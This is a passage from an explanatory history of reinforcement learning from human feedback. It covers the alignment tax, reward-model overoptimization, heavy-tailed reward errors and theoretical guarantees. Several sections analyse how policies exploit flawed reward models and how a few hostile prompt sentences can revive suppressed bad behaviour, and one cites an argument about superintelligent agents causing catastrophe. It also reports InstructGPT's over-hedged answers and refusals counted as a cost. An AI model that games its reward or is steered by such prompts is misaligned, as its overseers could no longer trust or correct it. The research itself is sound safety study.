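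On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also wrote about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but it was no less biased on two standard tests. Some of its mistakes seem to come from the feedback itself. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it listed so many factors and possible outcomes that it never plainly answered. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility.

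InstructGPT also beat a model that had only imitated demonstrations, winning about 73% of comparisons. But InstructGPT had learned from rankings as well as the same demonstrations, so this result also doesn't show how well a model would have done if OpenAI had spent the money for rankings on more demonstrations.

### The alignment tax in numbers

Training with human feedback took little computing compared with GPT-3's original training. Ouyang and colleagues measured both in petaflop/s-days, each a day's work for a machine that does a million billion operations per second. The original training took 3,640 of them. Learning from demonstrations took 4.9, or about 0.13% of that, and the reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6%. Leike's rough estimate of 5% to 20% for the whole project is higher because it includes researchers and labelers, who evidently accounted for most of the expense.

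The loss of ability was easier to see, with human feedback lowering the largest model's scores on several standard tests. Mixing in text from GPT-3's original training data reversed much of the decline. The scores below are for models with 175 billion parameters, with and without worked examples in the prompt. Higher is better, but the scales differ between tests.

| Test | GPT-3 | Human feedback | Human feedback with original text mixed in |
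|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions on a passage), with examples | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, without examples | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (passages that need counting or arithmetic), with examples | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, without examples | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, with examples | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English, without examples | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), with examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
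| HellaSwag, without examples | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The fix adds a term to what training maximizes:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[log π(z)]

Here z is a piece of text from GPT-3's original training data, and log π(z) is higher when the policy predicts that text better. The coefficient γ sets the weight of this term, and Ouyang and colleagues used 27.8. The term trains the policy to keep predicting ordinary text well while it learns to get higher scores from the reward model.

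Strengthening the KL penalty, a simpler fix, didn't work. When the researchers raised β to a hundred times its usual value in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the reward fell sharply and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the policy's responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts rarely require. The original training data covers a much wider range.

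The table also shows that the fix hardly helped on DROP without examples, where the score stayed at little more than half of GPT-3's. Most of that loss came before reinforcement learning, when learning from demonstrations lowered the score from 27.5 to 15.8. The fix also reduced the gain in truthful answers. On questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3 gave a true and informative answer 25% of the time. Human feedback alone raised this to 75%, but with the original text mixed in it was 69%. The fix also depended on when training stopped. When the researchers trained a small model for twice as long, its reading scores began above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

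How much these losses matter depends on what people want from the model. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 on large public collections of standard language tasks, and labelers preferred InstructGPT to those models almost 80% of the time. The lower DROP score did not matter to a customer who wanted advertising copy, but a customer who wanted figures extracted from reports might have lost a good deal, which an average preference score would not show.

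### Whether larger models pay less

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI researchers, began by measuring the alignment tax of a much lighter method than reinforcement learning. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put 14 invented conversations, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate, before each input to the model. On two tests of writing Python code, this long prompt made small models do much worse, apparently because it confused them, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better with it. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it made models of every size slightly worse. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

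In April 2022 Anthropic published results for the full method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The paper reported that small models lost ability across a wide range of tests after the training. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and as well as before when it did. Human feedback also made models already trained on code better at programming. A researcher who had studied only small models would have wrongly concluded that alignment training reduces the ability of larger ones too.

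This pattern is appealing because the largest systems matter most for safety, but it covers a limited range of sizes at one company, and later evidence is more mixed. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compares how often models refuse culturally sensitive and less sensitive questions. Among 17 models of known size, the extra refusals on sensitive questions had no clear relation to size, and the training recipe seemed to matter more. The answers that models did give were no less accurate after alignment. The tax in this case consists of withheld answers, which a test that scores only the answers given would miss.

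Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, have revived the question of whether alignment training makes models less capable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained such a model on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more. The loss may depend on the form of the examples, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that safety examples with shorter reasoning do less damage. These experiments trained models to be safe, often by imitation, and don't show that learning from human preferences has the same effect. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes from the wider literature that developers should measure safety and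 usefulness together, and should not assume that improving one must reduce the other.

### The case for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from 2024, treats results like Anthropic's as grounds for a strategy. It predicts that investment in more capable AI will continue whatever safety researchers do. A safety method that put its users at no disadvantage would then be good, but one that made systems more capable would be better, because even a company that cared nothing for safety would have to adopt it to keep up. The essay's extreme case is a technique that would eliminate the risk of catastrophe and be so useful that nobody could build advanced AI competitively without it.

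RLHF is their main example. They grant that it is imperfect and probably won't scale. But it makes the outputs of the leading models less toxic and dangerous, and every major lab uses it, in their view mainly because a lab without it would fall behind. They also cite OpenAI's o1 reasoning models, which resisted jailbreaks much better than earlier models, and attribute this to rewarding each step of reasoning. That example is weaker because OpenAI had not said whether it trained o1 that way. In their earlier survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers, about 65% rejected the idea that advancing capabilities and alignment are mutually exclusive.

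The argument about incentives is strong. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which describes a different safety technique, similarly argues that developers are more likely to adopt a method if it is simple to add to their existing training and does little harm to capabilities. RLHF spread quickly for reasons unrelated to worst-case safety.

In the comments, one reader objected that the essay had conflated two quantities that can move in opposite directions. The first is how much alignment work reduces an AI system's average usefulness. For RLHF this may well be negative, meaning that the system becomes more useful. The second is how much harder it is to build the nearest safe AI that could transform society than the nearest dangerous one. The second can't be inferred from the first. Suppose human feedback raises the share of office tasks that a model completes from 40% to 70%, so that the first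 quantity is negative today. Ten years later, a dangerous system might cost $100 billion to build and an equally capable safe one $150 billion, because someone has to find and remove rare catastrophic behaviour. Both systems would use human feedback, and it would not narrow the gap between them.

The essay's reply accepted this point. It said the aim was to find techniques that improve safety and capability together, so that builders would move towards safe designs voluntarily, and not to celebrate every capability gain from alignment research. That is a reasonable aim, but it turns the negative tax into a hope about methods nobody has found yet. RLHF is evidence only that a method from safety research can become commercially indispensable.

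Another commenter argued that the measurement mixes two effects, because labelers who judge freely reward both helpfulness and harmlessness. The commenter expected a model trained on judgments of helpfulness alone to be even more capable, since users often complain about refusals. On this view, most of the gain comes from rewarding helpfulness and most of the loss from rewarding harmlessness, so measuring them together hides the alignment tax.

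OpenAI's own procedure supports the commenter. During InstructGPT's training, labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user, even when a request might be harmful. They prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When asked for offensive text, it produced more toxic writing than GPT-3 did. In 2022, Anthropic trained models to be both helpful and harmless and found a tension between the two aims, though it eased as the reward models grew.

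Christiano's standard adds to the difficulty, because the dangerous system he wanted aligned systems to match also learned from human scores. Even a company indifferent to safety would have trained GPT-3 to follow instructions before selling it, if that took only a week of extra computing. InstructGPT should therefore be compared with a model trained the same way but without regard for harm, and the figures that show a negative tax don't include one. They do show that human feedback could get a model to do what people asked with little extra computing, which was a large part of what Christiano needed from a baseline.

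Some recent definitions don't allow a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score after safety training, or zero if the score doesn't drop. If the score falls from 80 to 76, the tax is 4, and if it rises to 84, the tax is 0. This definition suits researchers who want to repair the harm from safety training, but it leaves out the gains that the 2024 essay relies on.

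### Tasks that people judge slowly or badly

By 2026 human comparisons played a smaller part in training than they had in InstructGPT, because developers also relied on AI feedback and automatic checks, both of which save human time. With AI feedback, a model makes the comparisons, often by applying principles that people have written. People write and test the principles once, and the developer can then generate as many comparisons as its computing budget allows. Automatic checks don't require any comparisons.

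Researchers are extending automatic checks beyond mathematics and code. *SAVeR²* first trains a reasoning model on examples of reasoning about safety, then selects prompts of moderate difficulty, and finally trains the model on several automatically checked rewards. The aim is to make the model safer without weakening its general abilities. Where an automatic check captures what people want, human comparisons are no longer competitive, because they cost more and contain more errors.

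Human judgments keep their advantage where people can quickly tell which answer is better but nobody can write a test for it, as with the tone of a letter. All the favourable cost figures come from roughly this kind of work. A judgment took a few seconds in 2017 and a minute or two by 2020. InstructGPT's labelers generally had instructions to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, so the most difficult material tended to drop out before anyone measured the cost.

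Suppose instead that an expert needed a full working day to rank the responses to one prompt, as might happen with research plans or large software designs. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings would then take about 130 working years. Forty experts would need more than three years, and models go out of date in months. A developer could use fewer rankings, since later models learn faster from each one, or have AI systems do most of the judging. But human feedback collected as it was in 2022 would not be competitive for such work in cost or in date.

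More time and money don't help if people judge badly. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 choices and trained a model that was better at copying. Askell and colleagues found a milder case of the problem when they had contractors compare models in conversation. The contractors' ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed at 52 billion. The researchers didn't believe the two largest models were equally capable, and blamed the contractors' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. If the people giving feedback can't see an improvement, training on their choices doesn't reinforce it.

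Human feedback could stay competitive, in a relative sense, even on tasks with no automatic check and no competent judge, because a reckless developer would have no better signal either. Both developers would train their systems on what looks good to people, and both would get work that looks good but might not be good. Stiennon and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2020. They most wanted to extend human feedback to tasks that people can't easily evaluate, and they suggested training AI systems to help people judge.

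## 2021 to 2025: what can and cannot be guaranteed about a model trained on feedback

InstructGPT's win rates are averages over the prompts that OpenAI tested. From 2021 on, researchers tried to prove more general results about models trained on feedback. Only some of their theorems are reassuring, and all rest on assumptions that real systems only partly meet.

### When no single decision matters much

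In his 2021 essay on low-stakes alignment, Christiano described conditions under which ordinary training should be enough. The developer keeps collecting data while the system is in use and keeps retraining it. Let T be the number of decisions the system makes, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before the developer can retrain on the latest data. Let ρ (rho) be the most that a single decision can cost, including its later effects, if every later decision is an aligned one. Christiano's goal is that the system should lose no more, compared with an equally capable aligned model, than something of order

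ρ · k · √T

"Of order" means up to a constant factor. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as the system runs longer.

The first step in the argument is to split the total loss into one loss per decision. Suppose three aligned decisions in a row would yield 100. If the system's actual first decision were followed by two aligned ones, the result would be 99. If its first two decisions were followed by an aligned third, the result would still be 99. Its three actual decisions yield 96. The losses are 1, 0 and 3, which add up to the shortfall of 4. So it is enough to keep each loss small, provided the training objective measures these losses correctly. Christiano assumed such an objective for the sake of the argument.

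The √T comes from the theory of online learning, which deals with systems that learn while they act. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves a model's parameters a small step in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. If the loss is convex, which means bowl-shaped, with no separate dips to get stuck in, then the total excess loss is at most

D² / (2η) + η · G² · T / 2

Here D is the distance from the starting parameters to those of the aligned model, G is the steepest slope of the loss, and η is the step size. The first term accounts for the distance to the aligned model and grows as the steps get smaller. The second accounts for overcorrecting on each new example and increases with the step size. Their sum is smallest when η = D/(G√T), where it equals D·G·√T. G is proportional to ρ, so with immediate retraining the loss is of order ρ√T.

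Christiano worked through only that case and thought longer delays changed little. A crude way to handle them is to run k copies of the learner in rotation, so that each copy gets its feedback before its next turn. Each copy makes T/k decisions and loses about ρ√(T/k). Together the copies lose about ρ√(kT), which is within his goal.

For neural networks this is no longer a proof, because their losses are not convex and gradient descent may settle on a poor model. Christiano answered that such a failure would hurt aligned and unaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He added that any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. The standard theorem also compares the learner with one fixed model, while his aligned model improves over time. This did not worry him,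 because similar methods can give bounds against a changing model, and he would also have accepted a bound against the single most competent aligned model at the end of training. Nobody can compute the true loss from a decision whose effects take years to appear, so the realistic aim is to do as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what is known. He thought the experiments he knew of were consistent with this view and said he would revise it if other experiments were not.

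Suppose the constant in the bound is 1 and each decision is worth 1 on average. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and a million decisions, the loss is at most 1 × 10 × 1,000 = 10,000, or 1% of the total. With ρ = 1,000, the bound is 10 million, ten times the total, so it guarantees nothing. Retraining after every decision (k = 1) would lower it only to a million, which is still the whole total. As a share of the total, the bound is ρk/√T, so with ρ = 1,000 and k = 10 it would take a trillion decisions to get back to 1%. A system that can wipe a hospital's only records, or take control of its own training, has an enormous ρ, and the damage would come long before it had made a trillion decisions.

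One commenter liked that the assumption is about the world rather than the AI system, which makes it harder for a designer to assume the problem away. Another pointed out that although the system no longer has to generalize safely to new situations, whatever supplies the training signal has to judge those situations correctly. A later commenter thought existing techniques were already good enough to call the low-stakes problem nearly solved, though not proved. Whether that is right depends on how far a developer can trust the objective, which in RLHF is a learned reward model.

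### Optimizing a reward that is slightly wrong

A reward model that predicts people's choices well on its test responses may still give a policy the wrong training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that training changes which responses the policy writes, so the reward model's accuracy on earlier responses no longer guarantees good behaviour on the new ones.

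Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much overoptimizing against a reward model reduces true quality. Tracking true quality with human labels would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs. Finally, they optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

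They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. To measure how far the policy had moved they used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold reward followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where log is the natural logarithm and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. In both formulas a sets how fast quality rises at first and b how strongly the errors pull it down. Take a = 1 and b = 0.2, chosen for easy arithmetic. Under best-of-n the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, where it stands 1.25 above the start, and falls back to its starting level at d = 5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about the best of 1,400 responses, and all the gain has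 gone at about the best of 200 billion. Under reinforcement learning the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, whatever a and b are.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, which allowed more optimization. More data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but gold reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. This is mildly good news for the future of the method, but the evidence comes from only two policy sizes.

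In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might be sensitive to their training settings.

Collecting fresh comparisons along the way should help more. If a developer covers the distance d in m rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the reinforcement-learning formula applies to m short stretches of length d/m, and the sum is

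d · (a − b · log d + b · log m)

Doubling the number of rounds therefore adds about 0.69 · b · d to the final gold reward. This assumes that a and b stay constant across rounds and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues had tested neither assumption over repeated rounds. Christiano's low-stakes argument also relies on repeated rounds, which help only if nothing irreversible happens between them.

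Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout its training data, for example, it may keep rewarding length long after extra length has stopped helping. They reason that simple noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores would select partly for noise, but the gold reward would keep rising. With noise as variable as the gold reward, it would rise half as much as the proxy.

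Methods without a separate reward model also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to results from direct preference optimization and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

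Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple picture. Imagine that the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and always choosing the best of N costs a KL divergence of about log N. A policy allowed a divergence of K can therefore gain at most σ√(2K). But it can only pick out good responses that the data has something to say about, and M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The gain is therefore at most

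σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, the data term limits the gain to 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Five hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by about 37%, and the divergence worth spending goes from about 7 to about 13.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. Without label noise, a curve in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gold reward. A curve in log M did almost as well, so the evidence for very slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. They selected among responses the starting model had already written and did not train policies. Still, a developer who hopes to make optimization safe by collecting more comparisons should expect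 each doubling to help less than the last.

All these experiments leave out two dangers. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, whereas people sometimes choose a response that only looks better. None of the policies was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately, but Gao and colleagues thought later systems might be, and that the paper's formulas could then no longer hold.

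### Errors with heavy tails

The ceiling of σ√(2K) depends on the bell curve, under which extreme values are very rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what a KL penalty guarantees without that assumption. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. They proved that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policies have arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. When the error is heavy-tailed and true utility is light-tailed, such policies may be no more useful than the starting model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

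A numerical case makes this less mysterious. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ for large t, so that the starting model writes a response with an error above a million once in 10¹⁸ tries. Now change the policy so that it writes such responses once in 10,000 tries and otherwise behaves as before. The average reward rises by at least 100. The KL divergence is about

0.0001 × log(0.0001 / 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 0.0032

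and with a penalty weight of 0.1, training subtracts about 0.0003 for it. True utility hardly moves, because 9,999 responses in 10,000 are the same kind as before. If the policy instead aims for errors above a billion, once in 10 million tries, the average reward still rises by at least 100 and the divergence drops below 0.00001. With a light tail this bargain isn't available. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), the cheapest way to raise the average from 1 to 101 would cost a divergence of about 95.

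The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training, in which case true utility might grow too. They worried more about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the reward is huge, a policy under such a limit may gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme and its ordinary responses worse than by writing well.

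They also proved that if error and utility are light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then the best policy's true utility grows without bound as the developer relaxes the penalty. This can fail without independence. Suppose true quality follows a standard bell curve, and the reward model makes large random errors on middling responses, those between −1 and 1, but none on better or worse ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But selecting for ever higher scores finds middling responses with large positive errors, because these are much more common than truly excellent responses. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formally analyzes the problem without assuming independence and distinguishes the effect by its strength.

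Kwa and colleagues tested whether the rewards from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were heavy-tailed or light-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high reward. The best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02, a far worse trade-off than in the example. But the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

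Independent light-tailed errors would not cause the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues had seen. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and utility are not independent, because text that a reward model overrates also tends to be bad. Alternatively, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. In either case, they conclude, the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

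An obvious precaution is to cap the reward. A model that accepts only inputs of limited length already has a maximum reward, because it has finitely many inputs, but that maximum may be far too high to help. A deliberate cap prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it causes a different problem in tasks such as trading shares, where profits are heavy-tailed. An agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

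Another precaution is to replace the KL penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Rényi divergence, which weights large increases in probability more heavily. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of about (10⁻⁴)²/10⁻¹⁸, or 23, while the KL divergence was 0.0032. Zhang and colleagues proved that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for a broad family of heavy tails, those that shrink at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. The 1/t³ tail is heavier and falls outside that family. In their experiments, the new penalty also kept the learned reward closer to the gold reward than a KL penalty did.

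A more general argument is that no penalty of this sort will be enough for a very capable system. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a fixed reward for outcomes, whether learned from human choices or specified in some other way. In their model, nearly all possible outcomes are worth much less than the present state of the world. An agent that acts at random does no great harm, because reaching a drastically different outcome takes skill. A superintelligent agent has that skill, and would rearrange the world to suit even a randomly chosen goal. They prove that a learned reward avoids catastrophe only if it carries a very large amount of information about what people want, and a single comparison supplies at most one bit. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by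 the right amount both prevents catastrophe and gives valuable results.

Their conditions are more natural for an agent that reshapes the world than for a chatbot that answers one question at a time. Their model also assumes a fixed reward, whereas Christiano's low-stakes argument assumes continual retraining, which works only if people can still retrain the system.

### Provable protection against overoptimization

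By 2025 researchers had methods with actual guarantees against overoptimization. The best known comes from Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, who argue that the KL penalty is simply too weak. They use a measure called χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is equivalent to a coverage number

C = average over the policy's responses of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

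If a policy always gives a response that the reference model gives once in a million times, its KL divergence from that model is only 13.8, but its C is a million.

C is the right thing to penalize because it limits how large the reward model's errors can be on the new policy's responses. By a standard inequality, their average size is at most √C times the root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses. If the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and C is 100, the average size is at most 1. If C is a million, it may be as large as 100. Penalizing C therefore makes training pessimistic, in that a response gets credit for a high score only to the extent that the data could have shown the score to be wrong.

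In practice, this requires only a small change to direct preference optimization, which uses the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref for each response. Huang and colleagues add the ratio itself to the logarithm and limit extreme values. For a response that has become 1,000 times as likely, the logarithm is 6.9 and the sum is about 1,007. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely under a KL penalty, but only roughly ten times as likely under the new penalty.

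They prove that with n comparisons the trained policy falls short of any competitor by an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the competitor's coverage number. So the policy does about as well as the best policy that the data covers well, and halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons. They also construct a case in which the shortfall of direct preference optimization shrinks only as 1/log n, however the developer sets the penalty. Ignoring constants, a million comparisons would reduce the shortfall to 0.07 in that case, compared with 0.001 for the new method.

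A small experiment on summarizing Reddit posts used both the usual penalty and a much weaker one, with one or more passes over the data.

| Penalty weight | Passes over the data | Win rate, new method | Win rate, direct preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
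| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods perform about equally at the usual setting with one training pass. The new method's advantage is that it doesn't collapse when a developer trains too hard, though it also got worse after four passes with the usual penalty.

The guarantee holds only if people's choices follow the formula that links rewards to probabilities, the network can represent the ideal policy, and rewards have a known limit R. The number of comparisons needed grows with e^(4R). That factor is about 55 for R = 1 but nearly 500 million for R = 5, so the theorem is better evidence about which method is sound than about how much data is needed. Huang and colleagues show that no method can have a guarantee this strong when preferences don't follow the formula.

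Other guarantees have similar conditions. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model against a policy to give the policy's responses relatively low scores while still fitting the human comparisons. The method needs no KL penalty and has its own theoretical guarantee. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n if the data covers the relevant features of responses and the reward is a linear function of them. It warns that people who rely on such results in safety-critical uses could underestimate alignment errors, since real preferences may not be linear.

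Even with better assumptions, these theorems' protection against overoptimization would not be a worst-case guarantee. They bound the loss in average reward, which rare disasters hardly change. A policy proved to be within 0.01 of the best average reward could still give a response that scores −100 a hundred times in a million responses.

### Behaviour made rare but not removed

Training with a KL penalty doesn't eliminate bad responses either. The policy that exactly maximizes the penalized reward gives each response a probability proportional to

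π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β at 0.1, a response that scores 1 lower than another becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to it, but its probability never reaches zero. That reduction may be enough for ordinary users. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) asked how much protection it gives when someone chooses the prompt to bring the bad behaviour back.

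Their framework gives every sentence a score from −1 to 1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and treats the model as a mixture of two components:

P = w · P_bad + (1 − w) · P_good

The weight w is the share of the bad component before the model reads a prompt. Text that one component is more likely to produce is evidence for that component, so a prompt containing such text raises that component's share, just as an odd symptom raises the odds of a rare disease.

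Suppose the bad component starts with a share of one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt multiplies its odds by e (about 2.72). After 7 sentences, its share is still only about one in 900. After 14, its odds are slightly better than even, since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. After 21, they are more than 1,000 to 1, and the model behaves almost entirely like its bad component. If training had made the component a thousand times rarer, the odds would reach even at 21 sentences instead of 14, so protection grows very slowly as a behaviour becomes rarer.

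The theorem states this for any starting weight above zero. If each sentence can raise the logarithm of the odds by at least s on average, then some prompt of about

(log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / s

sentences brings the model's average behaviour score to within ε of the bad component's level, or lower. For w at one in a million, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 18 sentences. Having the model write n responses and keeping the best-behaved adds only log(n)/s to the length, so choosing among 1,000 responses costs an attacker about 7 more sentences when s is 1. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, lengthens the necessary prompt roughly in proportion to its own length. In a conversation the model's own refusals work against the attacker, because they are evidence for the good component, but they too only raise the amount of text needed.

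How much this proves depends on the assumptions. Any model can be written as a mixture, so that assumption is not restrictive. The important one is that the two components remain distinguishable, meaning that however long the text already is, the next sentence must still separate them by more than s on average. Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough, in which the separation shrinks slowly as the text grows. They also assume that the bad component stays bad whatever the prompt and that the model's parameters are fixed. The theorem does not apply if training has removed the behaviour completely, which would make w zero, or to a whole product in which other software screens prompts and responses.

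Nobody knows how to extract such components from a real model. As substitutes, Wolf and colleagues used copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, that they had fine-tuned to show a bad behaviour. For behaviours such as disagreeableness, they estimated log(1/w) at 18 to 30 and s at 5 to 20. These figures put the starting weight between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, yet a prompt of one to six sentences would be enough to reach even odds. In their experiment, the 13-billion-parameter chat model, trained with RLHF, lost its good behaviour after about three sentences. That agrees with the theory, but these are mild behaviours in one family of models, and the substitutes may be easier to tell apart than the real components.

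In the same experiments, the estimated separation s was about a fifth as large before alignment training as after it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF may make a bad behaviour much rarer but also more sharply distinct from the rest of the model's behaviour, so that each sentence of a hostile prompt has more effect.

They found it somewhat reassuring that better-aligned models require longer prompts, since a developer can limit prompt length. But for a model to withstand 100 sentences with s = 1, its bad component would have to start below about one in 10⁴³, which is far too rare for a developer to confirm by testing.

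## 2022 to 2026: the dispute over whether this research sped up AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Reuters reported an estimate by the bank UBS that it had about 100 million monthly users by January, and UBS's analysts could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Google and Microsoft began to race each other, and investment in AI rose. People who worked on AI because they thought it dangerous had developed much of the method behind ChatGPT, and some others who shared their fear accused them of bringing the danger closer.

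Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argued in general terms that practical alignment work speeds up AI. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users quickly taught to write racist messages in 2016, he thought newspapers would still be giving AI minor mentions on their inside pages. He compared practical alignment work to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so making bombs controllable also makes arsenals possible. In the same way, training a model to behave well makes it more attractive to customers, investors and governments. Nielsen saw this as a dilemma rather than a reason to stop, because practical work may be the only route to safe systems even though it speeds up the arrival of dangerous ones.

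Christiano had already replied to this kind of criticism in January 2023, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' profits, since imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He expected it to matter more over time, but thought other people would certainly have developed it by then. He also expected safety researchers to account for a small part of the field's progress, since they were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, replied that he was very confused to read this just after ChatGPT's success.

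### Ten billion dollars, converted into weeks

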